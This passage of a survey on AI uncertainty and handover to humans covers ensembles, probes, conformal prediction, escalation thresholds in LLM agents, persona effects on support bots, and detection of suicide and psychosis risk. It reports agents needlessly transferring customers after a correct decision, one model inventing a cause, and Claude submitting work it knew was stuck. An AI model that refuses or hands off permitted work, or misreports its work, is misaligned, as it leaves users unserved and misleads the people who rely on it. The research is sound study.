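An ensemble is a set of separately trained models that answer the same question, so training and running it takes several times as much computation as a single model. In *DEGRE*, Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues used three or five networks on each of twelve sets of medical images. They trained a small extra network to predict the ensemble's errors from the confidence and the entropy of its averaged prediction. This cut the error rate, averaged over all levels of coverage, by 68% compared with a standard ensemble. Disagreement between the networks may not explain all of that gain. When only two answers are possible, such as bleeding or no bleeding, the entropy follows directly from the confidence and adds no information.

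Different language models can also check each other, if they don't make the same mistakes. In programming, *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) found that two models often repeated a wrong program confidently, but usually not the same one. This approach looks much less reliable in law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model reached 90.5%.

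Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

With both error rates at 20% and ρ at 0.36, 9.8% of false claims get past both models. In one set of tests, pairing models from different developers lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, which in this example would reduce the figure to 8.2%. Cutting both error rates to 15% with ρ still at 0.36 would reduce it to 6.8%. A company choosing a second model as a checker should therefore care more about its accuracy than about who made it.

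### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers usually train one on answers they have marked right or wrong. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) instead trains probes to predict semantic entropy, so nobody has to mark the answers. Once trained, such a probe needs one pass through the model instead of ten sampled answers. But it requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models rarely have.

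### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's output into a list of plausible answers. Suppose a hospital's model sorts tissue images into normal, precancerous and cancerous, and the hospital wants the list to include the right answer at least 90% of the time. The hospital takes 99 images with known diagnoses and scores each one as 1 minus the probability the model gave the true diagnosis. It then finds the 90th smallest score, say 0.70. For a new image, the list includes every diagnosis with a score of 0.70 or less, which means a probability of at least 30%.

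The model rates a new image as 8% normal, 55% precancerous and 37% cancerous. Its list contains both precancerous and cancerous, so the system hands the image to a pathologist. Another image, rated 85% normal, has only one label on its list, so the system handles it without a pathologist. A list can also be empty. If the cut-off score were 0.40, a label would need a probability of at least 60%, and the first image would have no labels. The method in *No Need for Learning to Defer?* also hands over in that case. When two or more labels remain, it picks the expert with the best record of telling those labels apart. It reached 99.57% accuracy on one set of everyday images, but that figure comes from the best-performing setting and assumes detailed records on every expert.

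The 90% applies to all images together, not separately to those the system decides alone. Suppose 300 of 1,000 images get two-label lists that always include the right answer, and the other 700 get one label. All 100 permitted misses could then be among the 700, and the system would be right on only 86% of the images it decided alone. A hospital that wants 90% accuracy on those images has to measure it separately.

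### Confident errors

The most serious failure for handover is a confident error, because the case never reaches a person. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, sampled eight answers to each medical exam question from a small open model. All eight agreed on 59% of the questions, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong. That is about 79 wrong and 511 right unanimous answers per 1,000 questions, and a rule based on agreement could not hand over the wrong ones without also handing over the right ones. On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of unanimous answers were wrong.

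Using a larger model doesn't necessarily make self-agreement a better sign of accuracy. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that gpt-4.1 agreed with itself more than the smaller gpt-4.1-mini on graduate-level science questions but was no more accurate. When at least 80% of gpt-4.1's sampled answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Better knowledge may not prevent confident errors either, since *HACK* (2025) documents them on questions where tests show that the model has the right knowledge.

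Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, compared how well different signals detect errors that vary between samples and errors that a model repeats every time. They counted an error as repeated if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original answer. The table gives the AUROC for one model, Llama 3.1 8B, on science questions.

| Signal | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
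|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on other questions | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probe trained on similar questions | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus a second model's activations | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The researchers selected the repeated errors for not varying, so semantic entropy was bound to fail on them. Its score falls below 0.5 because right answers sometimes vary. The decline in the other signals is more informative, since the selection did not guarantee it. Adding a second model helped because the two models rarely shared these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one.

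As another remedy, Wang and colleagues searched for evidence against a unanimous answer and asked the model again. This changed between 14% and 26.5% of wrong answers, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of right ones, so most of the wrong answers stayed the same. They combined this test with a check on whether the eight explanations supported each other. The combined system answered 55% of the unanimous questions, with an error rate of 9.0%. Handing over the other 45% caught roughly 63% of the errors, compared with 45% if the same number of questions had been chosen at random.

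### Unfamiliar inputs

Most of these signals are less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. Token entropy measures how predictable the next word is, so a fluent answer on an unknown subject can still score as certain. Stated confidence falls, but not by enough, as the one-year guesses about age at death showed. Semantic entropy doesn't depend on training examples that can go out of date, and Farquhar and colleagues found that its advantage over a probe-like method grew when the questions differed from the probe's training data. It works on an unfamiliar subject if the model guesses differently each time, but not if the model repeats the same misconception.

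Probes lose accuracy on new kinds of data because they learn patterns from particular examples. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector of shared errors whose AUROC was 0.82 on familiar datasets and 0.64 to 0.66 on new ones. Ensembles can miss unfamiliar inputs. In the three medical datasets where Nguyen Hong and colleagues sorted the rejected images by cause, a plain confidence threshold rejected 78 ambiguous images and no unfamiliar ones. Their learned version rejected 42 unfamiliar images. Conformal prediction loses its guarantee when new cases come from a different source than the cases used to set the cut-off, because the guarantee assumes that the source is the same.

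### What a person can resolve

A high uncertainty score doesn't show why the model is uncertain. The bank chatbot's ten answers might have varied because the model had never learned the bank's rule, or because the limit is 60 days for debit cards and 90 for credit cards and the customer hadn't said which she used. The semantic entropy would be 0.90 in both cases. A member of staff can supply a missing rule, but only the customer can say which card she used, so the chatbot should ask her that itself, since a staff member would otherwise have to.

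Some questions have no agreed answer. If the customer asks whether she ought to report her brother for using her card, the staff member can explain what would happen next, but is no better placed than the chatbot to say whether she should. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes AbstentionBench, a set of 20 datasets that test whether models decline to answer when they should. The datasets include ambiguous and subjective questions, questions that nobody can currently answer, questions with a false premise, and questions whose answer has changed since the model was trained. A well-informed person can correct a false premise or look up a new answer, but handing over a question that nobody can answer wastes the reviewer's time.

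*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that confidence in an answer distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but barely distinguished wrong answers from attempts at unanswerable questions. A system therefore needs a separate test of whether the question has an answer.

### How often current models decline

Most benchmarks score both a wrong answer and no answer as zero, so a model can raise its score by guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge that subtracts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. Scores range from −100 to 100. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score in the original study, at 4.8. Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, later listed GPT-6 Astra at 44.

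On the current version, Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the most accurate model, at 79%. The hallucination rate, which is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined, is lowest for two versions of Gemini 4, at 4%. A tiny model, LFM3-1.7B, comes next at 8%. A model that knows little can therefore have a low hallucination rate if it declines often enough, but in a handover system people would have to handle all of those refusals.

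Training a model to reason may make it worse at declining to answer. *PhantomBench* (2026) attributes this finding to AbstentionBench. In the life-expectancy test, however, reasoning models were better calibrated than the others, so a developer who chose a model on calibration alone could miss the problem.

### Combining signals within a budget

A system can combine several weak signals into one score. Younesi (2026), in *Do I Need the Cloud?*, built such a system for a small model acting as an agent with tools for calendars, email and files. Whenever the small model proposes an action, the system decides whether to hand that step over. The handover goes to a larger model, not to a person.

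The system draws on six kinds of signal:

- the token probabilities of the proposed action
- the gap between the chosen tool and the next best one
- whether the command is well formed
- whether repeated proposals agree
- what has gone wrong earlier in the task
- how much harm the action could do

A simple statistical model, trained on past failures, uses these signals to estimate the probability that the action will fail. If the probability is below a lower threshold, the small model goes ahead. If it is between the two thresholds, the small model gets one chance to check or revise its proposal, and if it is above the upper one, the larger model takes the step. The thresholds are stricter for risky actions, such as deleting files. The system samples repeated proposals only when the signals that need less computation leave the decision unclear.

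Younesi set the thresholds on separate tasks so that about 30% of steps would go to the larger model. This method uses how the scores rank the steps, so it can work even when the probabilities are inaccurate. In a test of 52 single-step tasks, the probabilities were off by about 21 points on average. The combined score had an AUROC of 0.829 on those tasks, compared with 0.565 for token uncertainty alone.

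On 100 longer tasks, the small model succeeded 48% of the time alone and 69% with handover to the larger model. The larger model succeeded 82% of the time when it took every step. Handing over a random 30% of steps led to success 60% of the time, and the nine-point difference between using the signals and choosing steps at random could be due to chance. Much of the improvement therefore came from using the larger model for some steps, however they were chosen, and the evidence that the signals picked the right steps is weaker.

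A budget of 30% would also be hard to sustain with human reviewers. The tasks averaged 4.1 steps, so a reviewer would be interrupted more than once per task on average, and few people could match the larger model's typical response time of 1.5 seconds. The handover format would suit a human reviewer, though, because it includes the goal, a short summary of the situation, the proposed action and the reasons for doubt.

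## How language models choose between acting and escalating

A developer with a confidence score can write the handover rule in ordinary software and choose the threshold. The developer can instead leave the choice to the language model, by telling it to escalate when unsure or giving it a tool that transfers the case to a person. The model then behaves as if it had a threshold, handing over some cases and keeping others, although nobody set one.

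### Measuring a threshold that nobody set

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this hidden threshold in eight models, two each from OpenAI, Alibaba, Meta and Mistral. The test cases came from records of real decisions. The models had to predict whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender had approved a loan, whether readers had labeled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer had rated higher.

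Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read a case and a hint about how predictable such cases were. For a loan, the hint might be that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 were approved. The model then made a prediction and gave a one-sentence reason. In the second turn, it saw its prediction and chose to implement it or escalate to a human. Because every model received an accuracy figure in the hint, differences in how often they escalated should mostly reflect their willingness to act rather than their confidence.

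The researchers ran 250 cases for each kind of hint and plotted the share of cases the model escalated against its accuracy. They then fitted a straight line to the points. The accuracy at which the line crosses 50% escalation is the model's implicit threshold. The model hands over most cases only when its accuracy is below this threshold.

Each implicit threshold also implies how many reviews an error is worth, which is 1/(1 − threshold).

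| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of an error, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | no finite cost |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | no finite cost |

A threshold above 100% means that the fitted line never drops to 50%. According to that line, the model would hand over more than half of the cases even if it were certain to be right, which no cost of error could justify. Any of the other thresholds could be reasonable, because the prompt in this part of the study gave no costs. GPT-5-mini's would suit a business where errors cost little, and GPT-5-nano's would suit one where they cost a lot.

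A model's size and maker don't predict its escalation threshold. The two GPT-5 models differ by 38 points, and the larger one, GPT-5-mini, escalates less than GPT-5-nano. The two Qwen models differ by 25 points, and the larger one escalates more. If a lender replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini and kept the same prompt, nothing in its software would show that the escalation policy had changed. But where the model is 80% likely to be right about an application, the old system sent most cases to a loan officer, and the new one would decide most by itself.

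A single threshold also simplifies a model's behavior. Some models' escalation rates went up and down as accuracy rose, and the rates also depend on the subject of the decision. As a check, the researchers gave six of the models dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. Qwen3.5-9B predicted people's choices correctly 61% of the time, which is above its threshold of 56%, so it should have handed over fewer than half of the dilemmas, but it handed over 68%. The other five handed over between 84% and 98%, and removing the hint made little difference to most of them.

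### Estimating accuracy without a hint

A deployed model often has no hint about its accuracy and must rely on its own estimate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred this estimate from behavior. Suppose a model escalates 30% of loan applications both when the hint puts accuracy at 85% and when there is no hint. Its implied estimate of its own accuracy is then 85%. If it is right 75% of the time, it is overconfident by ten percentage points.

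The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%), counting even small gaps between estimated and actual accuracy. Average estimates ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B, although actual accuracy was between 75% and 80% for all eight models. The method assumes that removing the numerical hint changes only the model's estimate. If removing it also makes a model more or less willing to act, the method would wrongly count that as a change in confidence.

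The models' confidence in their own accuracy was largely independent of their thresholds for acting. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest estimate of its own accuracy and one of the two highest thresholds, so it was overconfident but still needed high confidence before acting. GPT-5-mini slightly underestimated its accuracy in most conditions but acted readily. Fixing a model's calibration may therefore still leave it handing over far too often or far too rarely.

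### Setting the threshold with a prompt

The simplest remedy is to tell the model how much worse a wrong answer is than escalating. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju added a sentence saying that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, which puts the ideal threshold at 75%. They also let the models reason for longer before answering. The table shows how often each model chose the option with the lower expected cost. The accuracy hint was present in every condition.

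| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With the cost sentence | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen, neither extra reasoning nor a sentence in the prompt stating the cost ratio did much alone. Reasoning made its predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less, so it acted on too many doubtful cases. GPT-5-mini gained from each change, perhaps because OpenAI doesn't allow its reasoning to be switched off completely. Two of the four rows score the models against a cost ratio that wasn't in the prompt, which is a little unfair. In the two rows with the cost sentence, which are fairer to compare, extra reasoning added 15 points for Qwen and 11 for GPT-5-mini.

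The prompt gave both the accuracy and the cost ratio, so the model only had to multiply the error rate by four and check whether the result was more than 1. Even in the best results, Qwen chose wrongly about one time in five and GPT-5-mini about one time in eight.

### What fine-tuning taught the model

Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, removed nearly all of these errors. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on written solutions that showed each step: taking the accuracy from the hint, calculating the error rate, multiplying it by the cost ratio and comparing the result with 1.

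The training covered hotels, loans and Wikipedia comments, with cost ratios from 2 to 50. The trained model scored 100% on almost every combination of dataset and wording, and 98.3% on the worst. It also scored 100% on the film ratings, which were not in its training data.

That result shows that the model learned a procedure that works on new subjects, but not that it learned to recognize its own mistakes, because the prompt supplied the accuracy figure. When the researchers removed that figure, the score fell to about 84%. The model still followed the same steps and did the arithmetic correctly, but it used an invented accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%.

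Even the 84% figure overstates how well the model estimated its accuracy on each case. A model that always guessed 80% would act when an error is twice as bad as a review, because the accuracy threshold for acting is then 50%. It would escalate at every tested ratio of 8 or more, where the threshold is at least 87.5%. Those choices are right for any case with a true accuracy between 50% and 87.5%, so a fixed guess does well without any information about the case. The exception is a ratio of 4, where the threshold of 75% is close to the model's guesses. At that ratio, the model chose correctly 48% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

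This kind of fine-tuning is therefore useful only if the developer has a trustworthy accuracy figure from another source, such as past results on similar cases or a calibrated score extracted from a model. But a developer with that figure can do the multiplication in one line of ordinary code, without errors or training.

A different kind of training offers better evidence that a model can learn to notice what it doesn't know. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 programming and database tasks and removed, made vague or contradicted three to five pieces of information in each. For example, a task might ask for a count of "quick" pit stops without defining "quick". The agent could question a simulated human, who answered only questions about real gaps. Its choice between guessing and involving a person is similar to the choice in a handover,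 although asking a question isn't itself a handover.

The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by trial and error. It earned 0.3 points for each question about a real gap in the task, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a bonus at the end based on the share of gaps it had found. The prompts did not identify the gaps. The model got better at finding them and asked fewer pointless questions, and training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks. The test used only 30 new tasks in each field, and every task contained gaps, so it gives little evidence of how the model would behave on the many real tasks that need no questions.

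Without this training, the leading models of early 2026 differed in how often they asked about gaps. On database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the gaps and Claude Opus 4.6 about 61%. The GPT models also asked little in programming, but Claude's figure there fell to 35%, so how often a model asks can depend on the field. In 45% of one class of its failures, Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted the work anyway.

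### How a customer's manner changes the outcome

In these experiments, the cases differed in difficulty or in missing information. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept the case the same and varied the user's persona. One part of the study used 132 customer-service cases, each with a written policy that determined the right outcome. Another language model played the customer, either neutrally or as one of eight personas. The main results cover 14 models.

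Unneeded handovers rose most when the customer persona wanted to know the reason for a decision. In 41 of the cases, the agent should approve the customer's request and close the case, because the policy allows a transfer to a manager only after a refusal. Conversations on these cases ended with a manager 3.8% of the time with the neutral customer and 31.2% of the time (179 of 574) with the customer who wanted the reason. The grader marked 152 of the 179 as wrong endings. The other 27 may also have been wrong, because the grader recorded only the first fault it found in each conversation and checked for wrong endings last.

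In one case, which the researchers followed across all 20 models in the wider study, a customer reports that her free-returns service has disappeared from her plan. The agent looks up the account, finds that the service was removed in error, and restores it. In the neutral version, the customer then thanks the agent and leaves, and 19 of the 20 models completed the case correctly every time. In the other version, she asks what rule led to the removal, without being hostile or pushy. Claude Sonnet 5.5 replied that it couldn't see the cause, offered her a manager, and transferred the case when she accepted. Sixteen other models also transferred her.

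All 17 had already made the right decision and carried it out, so the question that followed, rather than doubt about the case, caused the handover. Two versions of Gemini and a smaller model, Muse Glimmer 30B, told her that the removal was an error and closed the case. One of the Gemini models added that it had happened during an update, which nothing in the records supported. Deng and colleagues reject the explanation that the 17 were simply being careful, because the other two models had answered without inventing anything. That explanation still has some force, since a manager might be able to find out what went wrong. But the agents could have been just as careful by saying that the records gave no cause and closing the case, as the policy required.

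Other personas who kept talking after the decision had a weaker effect. When customers were worried about side effects, 21.1% of their approved cases went to a manager, compared with 14.1% for customers who wanted more options and 11.7% for those who asked several questions at once. The way conversations ended varied between personas, but the share of wrong decisions barely changed.

A customer's manner can also prevent a needed handover. In 34 cases, the policy required the agent to take a callback number and notify a manager. One persona gave up at the first refusal, often before the agent had done either. With this persona, wrong endings rose from 0.7% to 25.0%, and the share of cases completed correctly fell from 71.6% to 47.7%. A company would find it hard to notice real customers who give up this easily, because they don't complain.

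The size of the effect varied by model, just as the thresholds did in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's study. Across all 132 cases, the customer who wanted the reason lowered Claude Sonnet 5.5's completion rate by 12.4 points and Gemini 3.8 Flash's by 1.0, and raised Kimi K3's by 1.5. The margin of error for a single model is about 6 points, so only the change for Claude Sonnet 5.5 is clearly different from zero. The two studies suggest that a handover rate depends on the model, the prompt and the mix of users. A company that changes any of these should measure the rate again, and a test set with only polite customers who leave once they have an answer would miss many of the failures.

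### Angry customers and real ones

Anger had little effect in PersonaChatBench, where the persona who became frustrated when refused lowered the average completion rate by only half a point. But *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which anger did lead to a transfer. A simulated airline customer demands compensation for a flight that has already landed, and the agent correctly refuses. The customer asks whether it is calling him a liar and insists on a supervisor. The agent reasons that it can't grant the request and that arguing further is unhelpful, so it transfers him. Wu and colleagues count this as a failure, although a company might reasonably want its agent to transfer anyone who asks for a supervisor.

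Wu and colleagues also tested an instruction that told agents to expect insistent customers and defend their own reasoning. The simulated customers kept pressing a misleading suggestion until the agent explained why it wouldn't help. On airline tasks, this pressure cut Gemini 3.7 Flash's score by 53.3% without the instruction and by 15.6% with it. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the loss shrank from 52.4% to 28.6%. These figures cover every kind of failure, so they don't show how many unneeded transfers the instruction prevented. Wu and colleagues report that an aggressive customer could still provoke an unneeded transfer.

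Simulated customers may also be too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated customers volunteer information, put up with an agent's mistakes and never show real frustration. Agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and up to 77.8% with some simulated customers. The half-point effect of frustration in PersonaChatBench could therefore be an underestimate.

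Evidence from real users is scarcer. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports a live trial in which 1,328 people used a company's existing assistant and 1,346 used a redesigned one. The share of replies offering to connect the user to a person fell from 9.56% to 2.49%, and the share routing a user to a person on request fell from 5.60% to 3.08%. But the rate of actual handovers barely changed, from 8.56% to 8.20%. The redesign mostly reduced talk of escalation, so a company that counted only the assistant's replies would have wrongly concluded that far fewer customers were reaching a person.

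## How emotional risk is detected in a conversation

A detector of emotional risk has to distinguish people in danger from frustrated customers, most of whom need a better answer or perhaps a supervisor. Both groups often use the same words. "I can't do this anymore" could come from an airline customer whose refund has failed for the third time, a student the night before an exam, or someone planning suicide.

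### Four states that can sound alike

Frustration with the system or the company usually ends when somebody fixes the problem. Ordinary distress, such as grief or worry about money, is painful but doesn't put the user in danger. Someone who wants to talk about a breakup may not need a crisis number.

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions, which are false beliefs that evidence doesn't shift. Mania is a state of abnormally high energy and confidence, often with very little sleep. A detector that looks for sadness will miss mania in a user who feels wonderful. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of someone who hasn't slept for two nights and enthusiastically says he is invincible and can drive around the clock. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT might mistake this for play and reinforce the belief by exploring it.

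Suicidal thoughts, plans and intent call for different responses. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) used four levels based on a standard clinical scale. Kim, a psychiatrist, assigned a level to each of 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide.

| Level | What the post contains | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Suicide mentioned without personal risk, such as worry about a friend | Available resources |
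| Ideation | Hopelessness or a wish not to exist, with no plan | Direct engagement, a safety plan, follow-up |
| Behavior | Thoughts of a method, access to means, urgency | Prompt evaluation, removing the means |
| Attempt | A past or imminent attempt, a note, a goodbye | Emergency care |

"I wish I wasn't here" expresses a passive thought, while "I have the pills and picked a night" describes a plan and the means to carry it out. A system that can't distinguish the two statements must either treat every disclosure as an emergency or give people in immediate danger the same mild response as everyone else.

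### Keyword lists

The simplest detector compares each message with a list of words and phrases. It catches "I want to kill myself" and needs very little computation. It also flags "if this printer jams again I'll kill myself", because matching words can't detect irony. An English list misses "ya no quiero vivir", Spanish for "I don't want to live anymore", and slang such as "unalive" until somebody adds it. It would also miss a man who says he wants his sister to have his passwords but never mentions death.

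Character.AI, whose users chat with fictional characters, introduced a crisis-line pop-up triggered by keywords about suicide and self-harm, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*. Futurism reporters who tested the platform could often talk explicitly about suicide without any intervention. A keyword list can therefore miss even direct statements, which it should handle best.

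### Classifiers on single messages

A classifier is a model that gives each message a risk score, usually after training on labeled examples. It can recognize meaning in new combinations of words, so it can catch "everyone would be better off without me", which contains no obvious keyword. Companies can run one on every message, as with the companion app CHAI, which scans all user messages for self-harm content, according to its *Urgent Help and Support Services* page.

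This design is weak because a message's meaning can depend on earlier messages. Suppose a user writes that he has lost his job and his wife has left, then ten minutes later asks how long a life insurance policy has to run before it pays out. A classifier that scores the two messages separately may flag neither, because the first describes ordinary distress and the second is a consumer question.

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, found a real case in chats with Ash, a mental health chatbot. A user set up a private code in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colors stood for the level of risk. Black meant intense thoughts of acting, and red meant being about to act. When the user later wrote only in code, the message classifier didn't flag it. The chatbot, which had access to the user's earlier explanation, interpreted the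 code correctly and gave crisis resources.

Classifiers also have trouble grading risk. Krishnan and colleagues tested OpenAI's moderation service, which gives developers scores for self-harm content, by converting its scores into the four levels. They measured performance with F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into one number, and averaged it over the levels. The service scored 0.395, where 1 is perfect and random guessing would score 0.238. It put 69 of the 123 Behavior posts and 21 of the 54 Ideation posts in the Attempt level, which would have made many people who expressed a wish not to exist look like emergencies.

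The service did better at separating the two upper levels from the two lower ones, with an F1 of 0.860. This is only modestly above the 0.787 that labelling every post high-risk would have scored, since 335 of the 516 posts belonged to the upper levels.

A general language model graded the posts better when it had written instructions from a psychiatrist. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.562, and most of its mistakes were off by one level. Larger models did no better, and asking Haiku to reason before answering lowered its score to 0.435. Reasoning did help on a second set of short sentences written by clinicians, perhaps because a model is less likely to drift from the definitions than with a long, rambling post. Every method did worst on Ideation, where it is often unclear from text alone whether a person is exhausted or wishes to be dead.

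Kim wrote the definitions, the labels and the instructions to the models, so the language models' advantage may come partly from following his way of judging posts. The researchers also set the moderation service's cut-offs by hand, and better ones might have raised its score. All the posts were from forums and in English, so a good result on them does not show that a detector works in other languages or settings. Researchers are building tests for these, such as *SuiChat-CN* (2026), which concerns suicide risk in Chinese group chats.

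### Models that read the whole conversation

A language model that receives the full transcript can detect possible risk by connecting a question about insurance with a lost job, or a mention of passwords with a remark that things will soon be easier for everybody. It can also recognize when a request for a suicide note comes from a user writing the ninth chapter of a detective novel. Fiction remains difficult because someone can write about their own plans through a character, and the transcript may look the same as one from a user who is only writing a story.

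Stamatis and colleagues used such a model to audit 20,000 completed chats. The model read each chat four times. In the September 2025 half of the sample, it flagged 576 of 10,000 chats at least once, but 318 of those only once or twice. A system that read each chat once would therefore have flagged a somewhat different set on each run. The researchers had planned to send clinicians every chat that the model flagged at least once and the message classifier missed. This produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep up with, so the researchers required three flags out of four for the December half.

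Reading a whole conversation takes more computation than scoring one message, but companies can reduce the computation by screening messages in stages. In the app Ash, a fast model picks out any message that might be relevant, and a slower language model then checks it. If the second model confirms a suicide risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors the chatbot's replies more closely for up to five turns. The chatbot can still continue an ordinary conversation, which is useful when someone is talking about a suicide attempt from years ago.

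### The chatbot's own judgment

The chatbot itself also reads the conversation, and its developer can train it to recognize danger and respond. For example, Ash's separate classifier missed 80 chats in which clinicians confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm, but the chatbot gave crisis resources in 77 of them.

The other three concerned self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous "SH" at the end of the session. In another, the chatbot got the user to promise to contact a person but gave no phone number. In the third, it talked the user out of cutting without mentioning any resources, and the user left a grateful comment. Stamatis and colleagues counted all three as failures, although the third shows that a reply can be helpful without including a phone number.

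Most of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, and the chats came from people who had agreed to share their data. The company trained Ash on psychotherapy records. A general assistant that people use for homework and recipes might miss more signs of emotional risk.

As *DistressBench* showed, a chatbot that recognizes danger can still answer badly. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) tested small open models on Reddit posts about suicide. Llama 3.1 8B gave inattentive replies 49.2% of the time with no help, and 67.2% of the time when it first had to classify the level of risk. The rate was 0.7% with guidance and no classification step. Gemma 3 27B showed the same pattern. A developer who only adds an instruction to assess the risk may therefore make the replies worse.

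### What each company counts as a case

What a detector should flag depends partly on what the company does next. Anthropic runs a classifier on Claude.ai that brings up a banner with helplines. Its published protocol deliberately includes people asking how to help someone else, and fiction with significant themes of suicide or self-harm, so flagging a novelist who writes such fiction is not a false alarm by Anthropic's definition. This makes sense for a banner that the novelist can ignore, but the same detector would be a poor basis for contacting the novelist's family.

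Meta's detector has heavier consequences because it can lead Meta to alert a teenager's parents. According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), the company worked with parents and experts to define which chats to flag, including those with subtle references to self-harm, and built a separate AI system to find them. People review every flagged chat before Meta sends an alert. If the teenager's intent is still ambiguous, Meta alerts the parents, accepting that some alerts will be unnecessary.

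*An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes a "Help is available" panel that Google's Gemini shows when someone may need information about mental health. If there are signs of a possible suicide or self-harm crisis, Gemini shows a different panel that lets the user, with one touch, call, text or chat with a crisis line. That option stays visible for the rest of the conversation, so the user doesn't have to trigger the detector again.

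Character.AI told Axios that it had improved its ability to notice and intervene in messages from both users and AI characters (*Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"*, 2025). Scanning the characters' messages matters because a character can introduce self-harm into a conversation with a user who hasn't mentioned it. In October 2025, the company announced a ban on users under 18 (Fortune, 2025).

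None of these announcements gives the detector's sensitivity or false alarm rate. Anthropic published scores for Claude's replies, but not for the classifier behind the banner. Outside tests have had mixed results. Common Sense Media found that Meta AI failed to respond properly even when testers on teenage accounts explicitly disclosed active self-harm. Its review of Claude found that crisis resources appeared when users signaled self-harm or suicidal thoughts, but that Claude was inconsistent about when to inform, listen or refer the user to someone else.

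### How OpenAI defines and counts sensitive conversations

OpenAI has published more about its definitions than the others. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes detailed guides, which OpenAI calls taxonomies, to the features of sensitive conversations and of good and bad replies. The company first maps the possible harms, then measures them using tests, real conversations and user research. Outside mental health experts review the definitions. OpenAI then retrains the model, measures again and revises the taxonomy where necessary.

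There are three main taxonomies. The first covers psychosis, mania and milder signs such as an isolated delusion, and the second covers suicide and self-harm. The third covers emotional reliance, an attachment to the chatbot at the expense of the user's relationships, obligations or well-being. Emotional reliance is harder to rank by urgency because it may develop without any single alarming message. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to respond to a user who says he prefers talking to it over real people by thanking him and encouraging contact with others, a much weaker response than referring him to a crisis line.

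OpenAI applied these definitions to its traffic and published estimates in October 2025:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted these shares into numbers of people, based on more than 800 million weekly users at the time. The results were about 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning or intent, 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million with signs of heightened attachment. Some people belong to more than one group.

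Of the two figures for suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. The man with the passwords would therefore probably not have been among the 1.2 million. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change the estimates considerably because such conversations are so rare. The announcement gives no error rates, so readers can't tell whether the true number is likely to be higher or lower. The figures still give a useful indication of scale, and they would be alarming even if they were wrong by half.

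### When clinicians disagree

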